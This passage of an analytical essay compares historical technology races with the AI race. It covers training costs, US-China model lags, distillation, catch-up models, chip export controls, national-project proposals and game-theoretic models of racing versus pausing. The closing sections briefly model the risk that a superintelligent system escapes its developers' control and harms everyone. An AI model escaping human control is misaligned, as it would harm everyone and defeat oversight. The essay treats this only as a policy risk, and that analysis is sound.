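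There was good reason to reject Drexler's ideas. Reviewers in 2006 found no specific error in his calculations, but experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, reporting in 2004 that it had seen no evidence in scientific journals that the machines he described were possible. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), Marblestone, a nanotechnology researcher at MIT, took the molecular machines in living cells as evidence that something roughly similar was possible, but thought many of Drexler's details might be wrong.

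One dispute in the comments on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* shows how hard it was to settle the matter on paper. A physicist who had worked with scanning microscopes argued that atoms stick to things unpredictably, and that a molecular ratchet for dispensing them would sometimes run backwards. Another commenter replied that driving each step with 20 times the typical thermal energy would make reversals negligible. The chance of a reversal at each step would then be roughly e^(−20), or two in a billion. But at ten million steps a second, the speed Phoenix assumed, a machine would still slip about once a minute. Phoenix proposed spare parts at every level to cope with failures, but nobody had built a system to test this on.

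These doubts also help explain why there was no visible rival. Wartime governments were unsure about the atomic bomb too, but physicists could already split uranium in a laboratory. The Americans could therefore easily imagine Germans doing the same work. Molecular manufacturing had no comparable experiment, and an official who doubted that American scientists could build a nanofactory had little reason to fear a Chinese one. Marblestone said in 2014 that molecular manufacturing was not a known priority of any government.

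A frightening rival might still have changed this. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* says its author once believed that the technology would already exist if Americans had had credible fears in 2001 that Al Qaeda was working on it. Its author later concluded that the United States had lost the ability to run projects like the Manhattan Project after about 1969. That claim is hard to judge from this case because nobody attempted the project. Economic rivalry did have an effect, since Congress supported the NNI partly to keep the United States competitive, but ordinary nanotechnology was enough for that purpose.

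Scientists had their own reasons to avoid the subject. Drexler had written about "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that might consume living things, and the press took up the idea. Phoenix said that working on molecular manufacturing limited researchers' careers from the mid-1990s. He thought leaders of the NNI and the nanotechnology industry opposed the idea partly because fear of its dangers might lead politicians to cut funding for their work. Marblestone also thought that many scientists had shunned the field to protect their reputations. Szilard and Lawrence had campaigned in Washington for the atomic bomb, but the scientists best placed to campaign for molecular manufacturing had an interest in keeping their distance from it.

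Richard Jones, a British physicist and critic of Drexler, disagreed. He told Open Philanthropy that progress was slow mainly because the science was hard. He thought that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. Phoenix had once expected the finished technology to cost less than that by then.

Scientists' reluctance explains the lack of small grants better than the lack of a crash programme. The reviewers had recommended experiments, and a government could have paid for many of them without believing that nanofactories were feasible. But the quarrel over Drexler was largely American. Gubrud had expected Japan, Russia, China, India and Israel to join a race, and those countries had less reason to care about the NNI's reputation. Many countries followed the American lead when they set up nanotechnology programmes, so their choices were not fully independent.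 Even so, no country is known to have made a serious attempt, which suggests that doubts about feasibility mattered most.

### Could anyone have won?

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, note that molecular manufacturing does not exist and may not be feasible. If no amount of money could have produced a nanofactory by 2020, governments gave up nothing by refusing to pay for one. Their refusal would then be weak evidence that they would hold back from a weapon they believed would work. It does show that a forecast of military dominance is not enough to start a race when officials don't believe the technology can be built.

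A better test would be a technology that later proved to work and that a state could have developed early but did not. Soviet neglect of stealth comes closer, but the Soviet Union lacked the American experience with automatic flight control, so it may not have had much opportunity either.

A secret programme is also possible, though unlikely. Phoenix thought a government could hide one by hiring competent but little-known scientists. Marblestone replied that outsiders would notice the missing researchers, money and chemical shipments. He added that secrecy would slow the work because early progress in such a field depends on unexpected discoveries by people working on other things.

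Molecular manufacturing left an unusually long public record for an unfunded technology, because it had a bestselling book, dedicated organisations and a review ordered by Congress. Most proposals that governments ignored had none of these. Without a list of those proposals, nobody can work out how often a promising military technology leads to a race.

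## Artificial intelligence: the cost of leading and the cost of catching up

Molecular manufacturing had no working prototype, and governments did not pursue it. Artificial intelligence (AI) already has paying customers, so private companies develop it whether or not any government wants a weapon. The leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American, and their closest foreign rivals are Chinese. Each new leading model tends to cost far more to train than the last, but the cost of matching an existing model falls faster than the cost of any weapon described so far.

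### What a leading model costs

To train an AI model, a company uses large numbers of computer chips to adjust the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Researchers call the amount of calculation this takes *compute*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost has grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year.

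In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about $40 million to train. By July 2026, the most expensive training run had cost roughly ten times as much, or around $400 million. That means the cost about doubled each year for a little over three years, well below the general trend of 3.5 times a year. All these figures are rough because companies often keep their use of compute secret.

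The final training run is also only a small part of the cost. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of that presumably paid for serving customers. The rest includes failed experiments, which a follower may not have to repeat.

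### How fast the price of matching it falls

Better chips, algorithms and training data all make a given level of ability cheaper to reach. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guesses that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI, an AI safety organisation, gives a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, based on the model that reached each level with the least compute. Ho warns that such estimates rest on few data points, and that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests.

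If software cuts the compute needed tenfold a year and chips give 1.49 times as much for the money, the price falls about fifteenfold a year. Suppose that today's best level costs $400 million. After t years, matching it costs

$400 million / 15^t.

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching today's best, if software improves 2× a year | $400 million | $134 million | $45 million |
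| Matching today's best, if software improves 10× a year | $400 million | $27 million | $1.8 million |
| Matching today's best, if software improves 50× a year | $400 million | $5.4 million | $0.07 million |
| Training the leading model of the day, at 3.5× a year | $400 million | $1.4 billion | $4.9 billion |

In the middle case, the price halves about every three months, whereas the price of enriching uranium took roughly 12 years to halve. If we use the three-month rate in the preemption model and leave its other figures unchanged, the threatened leader has a lead of about seven months and pays five times as much as the follower.

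The prices in the table are for one successful training run. A newcomer would also need researchers, experiments and a data centre. Even for the run itself, $1.8 million in two years is probably too low, because some improvements work best at large scale and a cheap run would miss part of their benefit. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design at a very small scale, and 26 times less at thirty times that scale.

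Ho also thinks that much of the measured improvement comes from better data, some of it produced by stronger models. To that extent, the price falls because somebody has already built the leading model. In AI, it is therefore hard to separate what a state saves by waiting from what it saves by following a leader, and a state could not count on the same fall in cost if every leader stopped.

Using AI is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given score on standard tests has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms account for about a threefold fall a year, and the rest comes from cheaper hardware and competition.

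### How long a lead lasts

Most measurements of the lead compare closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

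A government that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets abilities about three months behind those of the leading models without paying for the training, though it still needs chips to run the model. No other technology in these cases has saved followers as much money.

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. Raschka found that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, lagged by 95 days. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the online analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates about a month and a half from a popular index that heavily weights short programming tasks. On Epoch's broader Capabilities Index, the same model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Epoch AI itself reports an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026.

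Followers also do better on tests they can prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and by eight to ten months when they are private. Raschka's figure of three months may therefore be too low for a government that needs a model to handle unfamiliar problems.

Cybersecurity is closer to military use, and the gap there is wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks, but only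 one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. It therefore lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But scaling01 points out that none of the 35 test results Moonshot published covered cybersecurity, so they could not show whether Amodei was wrong.

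A model that is half a year behind can still do serious harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached users. An attacker does not need the best model to exploit a target that has not updated its software.

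### What unreleased models add

All these comparisons start from the day a model became public, and a company may have been using it for some time by then. If H is how long the leader keeps a finished model to itself, and h is how long the follower does, then

true lead = measured lag + H − h.

If the leader waits two months before releasing a model and the follower waits two weeks, a measured lag of three months between releases means a true lead of four and a half months. Anthropic announced a powerful model called Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been using at least a version of it since 24 February. scaling01 estimates that American companies also test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, which could add another month.

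The usual figures can also mislead because they measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. A government worried about its rival's newest model needs to know how long it will take to match that model. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the usual measure, but scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would need about nine to eleven months from April to match Mythos Preview.

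That projection may have been slightly too long. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and by Raschka's measure it matched Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 a score of 166 on Epoch's index, and scaling01 estimates 161 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. If Raschka's measure and Epoch's index broadly agree, Moonshot took at most seven months to pass Mythos Preview.

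Keeping a model private can lengthen the true lead as well as hide it, because rivals cannot learn from a model they cannot use.

### How followers manage with less compute

Chinese companies have stayed this close with much less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Ho considers three ways Chinese companies could make up for having less compute.

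Followers could invent better methods than the leaders, but he doubts that they will do so consistently, because testing a new method takes compute and the richer companies can also pay more for talent. Copying others' methods works better. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, showed that a model could solve harder problems by working through them at length before answering, and several companies followed within months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, may have trained its version with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models.

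The most useful method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Researchers have used about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process, to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model into smaller ones. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Ho thinks distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten, and that the savings are largest for narrow skills. Much smaller models also lose a lot of ability. DeepSeek's original model scored 71.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, while its smallest distilled version scored 33.8 per cent.

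An AI company that sells access to its model also sells some of what a follower needs to copy it. Rivals get no comparable help from a stealth fighter, because engineers can't learn how to build one by seeing it fly. This is part of why the Gillis found imitation so slow.

### Gan's model of catching up

*Catch-up time* is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. The economist Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that catch-up time can be much longer than the follower's current lag, because followers depend on the leader for much of their progress.

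In the simplest version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the gap therefore shrinks in the next month by about

a + δG.

At the start the gap is wide and most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. As the gap closes there is less left to copy, and near the end the follower has only its own research. Starting from a gap of G₀, it catches up after

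T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a).

Before the leader stopped, a follower that was just keeping pace lagged by

G₀/(a + δG₀).

Suppose the lag is six months and catching up takes twelve. The two formulas are consistent with these figures only if diffusion initially contributed about 3.9 times as much to the follower's progress as its own research did, or 80 per cent of the total. In the first six months after the leader stops, the follower closes nearly 70 per cent of the gap, and it needs another six months to close the rest. With no diffusion and the same initial speed, it would have caught up in six months.

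Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers a future period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

The twelve months are an assumption. Both the lag and the catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the rates of research and diffusion to fit them. The 81 per cent follows from those choices, and nobody has measured it. With the same catch-up time, a lag of four months would imply a share of 94 per cent, and a lag of eight months would imply 58 per cent. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress.

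The general point needs fewer assumptions. A follower that mostly copies will slow down when the leader stops, so the leader can pause for longer than the size of its lead suggests. In the simple version, a leader that slows down indefinitely loses some of its lead but keeps its place, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone.

During an agreed pause, the leader also has less and less time to discover cheating, even if both sides keep their word. Both go on acquiring chips, so a follower that later broke the agreement in secret could close the same gap faster. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The leader therefore needs increasingly good monitoring, which after about 19 months costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. If monitoring cost half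 as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts.

### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong argued that AI could upset the balance between major powers through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation of systems quickly designs a better one. A rival a few months behind might then be many generations behind in technology. They thought a gap that large was much more likely than a single new weapon to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. They did not think automated weapons alone would upset the balance, because a state with slightly worse drones could still rely on nuclear deterrence.

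The argument depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI makes progress s times faster, a lead of L months is worth sL months of progress at the old pace. To get ten years ahead, the leader would need research to go 20 times faster during a six-month lead, or 40 times faster during a three-month lead.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern accepts that the United States might reach human-level AI a year or two before China, and asks, "Then what?" Its success would prove to every other country that human-level AI was possible and give them some idea of how to build it. The winner could launch cyberattacks on rival programmes, bomb them, or try to get the United Nations to ban them. It could also license the technology to its rivals, or enjoy a year of fast economic growth until they caught up. Gwern doubts that those who favour racing have settled on any of these options, or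 that a real government would carry out the drastic ones.

The United States made little use of its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, which supports Gwern's doubts. Shulman and Armstrong had considered this case and argued that AI would let the leader keep its monopoly with much less loss of life and resources than a war to preserve the atomic monopoly. Their argument answers the objection only if the speed-up is very large.

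AI has begun to speed up AI research, but by much less than twentyfold on the available evidence. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which they completed code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. That fourfold rise is in coding output, which is only part of research. Mantell and Stewart report a test in which six AI models attempted 11 realistic tasks from Epoch's own work, and the testers concluded that the models could not yet automate that work. Ho wrote in April that AI's help to the leading companies might be noticeable but had not changed the competition between them.

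These results describe AI that assists researchers, while Shulman and Armstrong were writing about AI that replaces them. Whether full automation would set off an explosion depends on how hard new improvements are to find. Software progress could feed on itself if doubling the total research effort to date more than doubled the software's efficiency. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho leans towards thinking there would be no explosion, because many of the best improvements seem to need ever larger training runs, but he gives about a 15 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software in one year.

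Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviews the literature and finds that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, which supports the case for a compute bottleneck. The economist Phil Trammell sees another limit in how well millions of automated researchers could divide their work and combine the results. If compute is the main limit, a large stock of chips would matter more than a few months' lead, and a follower with few chips could fall further behind even if it knew all the leader's methods.

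The leader would also have to turn its research into military power. A new missile or submarine design needs a factory, and even a large data centre takes about two years to build. A short lead is more likely to matter for cyberattacks, which need no factory. But a state trying to disarm a nuclear rival would also have to deal with the rival's submarines and mobile missiles, and a failed attempt could be catastrophic.

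A follower can also take the lead for a while without finishing first. In Gan's example, a follower that worked secretly through a three-year pause would overtake the waiting leader. But it would then have nobody to copy, and its own research would run at only about 13 per cent of the leader's speed at the same level, so the leader would still reach the final stage first after restarting. The temporary lead would help the follower only if it could use it before then.

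So far Gwern's argument is stronger than Shulman and Armstrong's. A lead of three to seven months, even with a few more for unreleased models, would not be decisive at today's pace of research. Shulman and Armstrong's case would become much stronger if AI began to do most of the research and the leader stopped selling access to its best models. Governments might start to race before that happened, because in the preemption model they are willing to pay for an advantage if they believe it will be permanent.

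### Restricting chips

A leader can also try to make catching up more expensive. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and of the most powerful chips for training language models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Chinese companies could no longer simply buy the best American hardware.

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Export controls cannot explain all of that difference, because China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together and would have bought fewer chips anyway.

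Raising a follower's costs would not, by itself, delay it for long. If the cost of matching a given model halves every three months, controls that doubled the follower's cost would delay it by about three months, and a tenfold increase would delay it by about ten. If software improved only twofold a year, doubling the cost would delay the follower by seven or eight months. Secrecy about the centrifuge was expected to cause a delay of two or three years, but the cost of enrichment was falling much more slowly than the cost of matching an AI model.

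A shortage of chips raises the price of a training run and limits how many experiments a company can do and how many copies of a finished model it can run. A government could download an open-weight model and still be unable to use it on the same scale as its rival. This difference in scale would matter most if AI systems were doing the research.

Hardware controls do not stop followers from copying methods or distilling models. Gan's calibration suggests that protecting methods and models could delay a follower more than restricting hardware. Halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months and cutting its own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5. Gan leaves out what each measure would cost, and halving diffusion may be much harder than restricting chips because researchers change jobs and companies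 need to sell access to their models.

Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them through foreign cloud services, and in the longer run China may make its own. Ho expects the controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said the gap may be widening.

The measured lags do not yet show this. In Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's reasoning model was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap was narrowing. SemiAnalysis's *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which open models close in on a leader that then pulls away, so a few releases can't establish a trend. Four years of restrictions have not given the United States even a one-year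 lead in publicly available models, though Chinese developers might have been closer still without them.

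## Artificial intelligence: would a state pay for a crash programme?

American technology companies already invest a larger share of GDP each year than the US government spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landing in any year, and AI accounts for most of the recent growth in that investment. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up what five of them plan to invest in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. The total of up to $828 billion is not far below the American defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. A government considering a crash programme therefore has to ask how much its own money would add.

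### Who pays now

The 2025 figure in the table comes from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026), and the forecast comes from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026).

| Spending | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | 0.4 per cent |
| NASA, 1966 | 0.75–0.8 per cent |
| Largest cloud companies, 2025 | 1.4 per cent |
| Five technology companies, 2026 | About 2.6 per cent |
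| American AI data centres, yearly average for 2025–2032 (forecast) | 3.6 per cent |

The company figures also cover things like Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets, and many of the data centres will serve ordinary customers. But even a third of the 2026 total would exceed NASA's share at its peak. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the data centre boom to be larger, relative to the economy, than the American canal, railway, electrification and highway booms.

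Governments spend much less, though neither the American nor the Chinese government publishes a full total. The US Defense Department requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, about 0.04 per cent of GDP. Bank of America estimated that the Chinese government would invest up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) in AI in 2025, more than half of all Chinese AI investment. That would be about 0.3 per cent of China's GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's share, but China spread the money over many projects.

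Companies and investors do most of the American spending because they expect to profit. The atomic bomb, the stealth aircraft and the Moon rocket each had one likely customer, so nobody built them until a government was worried enough to pay. An AI company can sell one model to millions of people, and investors will fund years of losses if they expect large profits later. Fear of coming second still matters, but the rival is usually another American company. Van Nieuwerburgh cites research on how competition for future profits can produce very large investment under great uncertainty, much as the preemption model would predict.

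The US government gets fast progress from this without paying for it, but not a secure lead, because rivals can learn from the models these companies sell.

### When investors and voters object

Companies that depend on investors can also lose investors' support. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, five of the largest technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) invested a total of about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. He expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, exceed the cash their businesses generate. The companies increasingly rely on lenders and outside investors for the rest, and this money was getting harder to raise by the autumn. Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September.

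Shares fell sharply on 30 October, partly because of worries about the cost of AI, and again on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that aimed to curb data centres. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 per cent of the American data centre capacity expected in 2028. Shares in smaller companies that rent out computing power fell most, and two of these companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value in a month.

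So far this has made spending grow more slowly, but spending has not fallen. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled at the end of October that they would keep investing. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who now expects growth to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still expects the industry to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

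Investors also restrain spending for different reasons than a government would. Truman feared deficits, whereas investors want a return and dislike delay as well as waste. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) describes a fall in tech stocks in September after AI executives called for slower development. Investors might therefore also withdraw funding from a company that paused to make its systems safer.

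If private money ran short, the companies could turn to the government, and the race with China would be their best argument. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies already use this argument to seek unconditional public support, and that it makes any limit on their power look unpatriotic. Their interest in public money is a good reason to look for other evidence about China, though it doesn't make their warnings false.

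### Proposals for a national project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. In November 2024 its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning a system at least as capable as people at nearly every kind of mental work.

The best-known forecast of a government AI project is *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He compared AI with the early weeks of Covid, when the American government did little until the danger was close and then spent trillions of dollars. He expected the mood in Washington to change "around 26/27", perhaps after a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in the AI companies, and a government project to follow by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading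 companies to agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the government might work with the companies much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without needing to own them.

His main reason was security. He thought private companies could not protect their models from Chinese intelligence, so any American lead would vanish once someone stole the weights. He also doubted that any democracy would leave company heads in charge of what might be its most powerful weapon.

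Aschenbrenner did not work out in detail what such a project could build, but *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated how much computing power it could buy. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be worth about $122 billion a year in 2025, and NASA's peak share about $244 billion. At the higher level of spending, a national project could by the end of 2027 train a model with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. It would need the equivalent of 27 million of the H100 chips that AI companies were then using, and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could find the power by redirecting power plants that companies had already planned.

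Private spending has since overtaken this budget. Three years at $244 billion come to $732 billion, less than the five companies plan to invest in 2026 alone. A government that added another $244 billion a year would raise the total by about 30 per cent. If computing rose in proportion, and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, each new level of training compute would arrive only about two months sooner. Some of the money would also push up the price of chips, an effect that Berg and Ho left out.

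A government could gain much more by pooling the chips companies already have. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which is worth about a year. Most of the cost would not appear in the budget. The companies and their customers would lose the use of the chips, and investors would lose much of the profit they had been promised. China could pool its chips as well, though it has far fewer.

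Extra chips also would not shorten every step. Developers usually run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and some of these experiments cannot start until the results of earlier ones are known.

### What has happened since

As of early December 2026, the United States has no publicly known project of this kind. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true. But he expected Congress to provide the trillions of dollars, and so far the money has come from companies and their investors.

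The US government has taken more control over how companies release their AI models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

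Aschenbrenner was therefore right that officials would not leave these decisions entirely to the companies, but they used legal powers to intervene, which cost almost nothing compared with a national project.

Critics of his forecast point out that armed forces depend on many technologies that never had a Manhattan Project. Modern weapons need electricity and computers, yet the American government mostly buys these from private industry and keeps only the last steps of making a weapon secret. If AI is a general input like these, the armed forces can buy it and add their own data and tools.

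Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a stolen model works at once, whereas stolen electricity technology does not produce a finished weapon. But protecting models takes guards, vetted staff and secure computers, and a government can require companies to provide these without paying for the data centres. A national project would become more likely if companies could not meet these requirements, or if the government wanted to end all sales of the best models, in which case somebody would have to replace the lost revenue.

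### Would racing defeat itself?

Many supporters of a race assume that the first state to build *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), a system far better than people at almost everything, would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the same assumption but argue that such an advantage is a reason not to race. If China believed an American project was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have good reason to attack the project's data centres before the Americans finished.

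On their account, the United States could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. In the first, its rivals have not understood what ASI could do, but then it has nobody to race against. In the second, it keeps the project secret, which is unlikely because the data centres are so large and even the Manhattan Project leaked. In the third, its rivals think they could still win, which would mean a close race with little time to make the system safe.

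A state that avoided war would still have to control the ASI it built. A decisive advantage probably requires progress too fast for rivals to match, which leaves less time to develop methods of control. Even a controlled ASI would give the few people in charge of it enormous power, which they might use to take over their own country. If a government had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each of these three dangers, it would have about a 51 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

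The threat of attack is the weakest part of this argument. In Bas and Coe's model, a state never gains from preventive war if the war would harm it enough, and a war between the United States and China could be extremely harmful. Katzke and Futerman reply that China might limit itself to a cyberattack or a conventional strike, and they cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly used force. Players in a game do not suffer the consequences of an attack, though, and the United States never attacked the Soviet bomb programme.

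China also has the cheaper option of continuing to follow, because its companies are only months behind and learn a great deal from American models. This fits the third of Katzke and Futerman's situations, and it may be why today's competition has not led to threats against data centres. A secret American national project would remove that option. Aschenbrenner wanted tight security to protect the American lead, but if that security worked, China would have more reason to attack.

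Katzke and Futerman think states can avoid the race because they face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustrative figures, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is better when

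10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 11 per cent. On these figures, very little trust is enough.

Another example in the same paper leads to a very different answer. In this one, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an ASI that it builds, and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control. On these estimates, a state that cares only about its own survival would race, and would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. The two answers differ only because the examples make different assumptions about what a government thinks it would gain from mutual restraint and how dangerous it thinks ASI would be in its own hands. Officials who are confident of controlling their own system will want far more proof that the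 other side will hold back.

Such proof may be hard to get. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspectors could distinguish an ASI project from most civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres. They accept that this could change if developers learned to train on scattered machines or with much less computing. By 2026 the computing needed for a given level of ability was falling fast, and companies were building enormous data centres for ordinary business, so inspectors would have to find out what a data centre was doing as well as where it was.

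### The case for a moratorium

Trust matters less if a state would stop out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this could happen. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance that its system will escape control and harm everyone. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W measures how much better it is to win than to lose. C measures how bad a loss of control would be, on the same scale. Two more variables are the leader's advantage in capability, Δ, and the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build ASI, σ.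 If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B is 0.15/σ. If σ is 0.1, this raises an even chance of winning to 82 per cent.

A state whose chance of winning is P when both make the same choice will keep to a mutual pause if

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/0.15 − 1.

It will pause even if its rival is racing when

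C ≥ 0.85W(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/0.15 − 1.

For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds.

| | Mutual pause holds if C is at least | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller gain from winning (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
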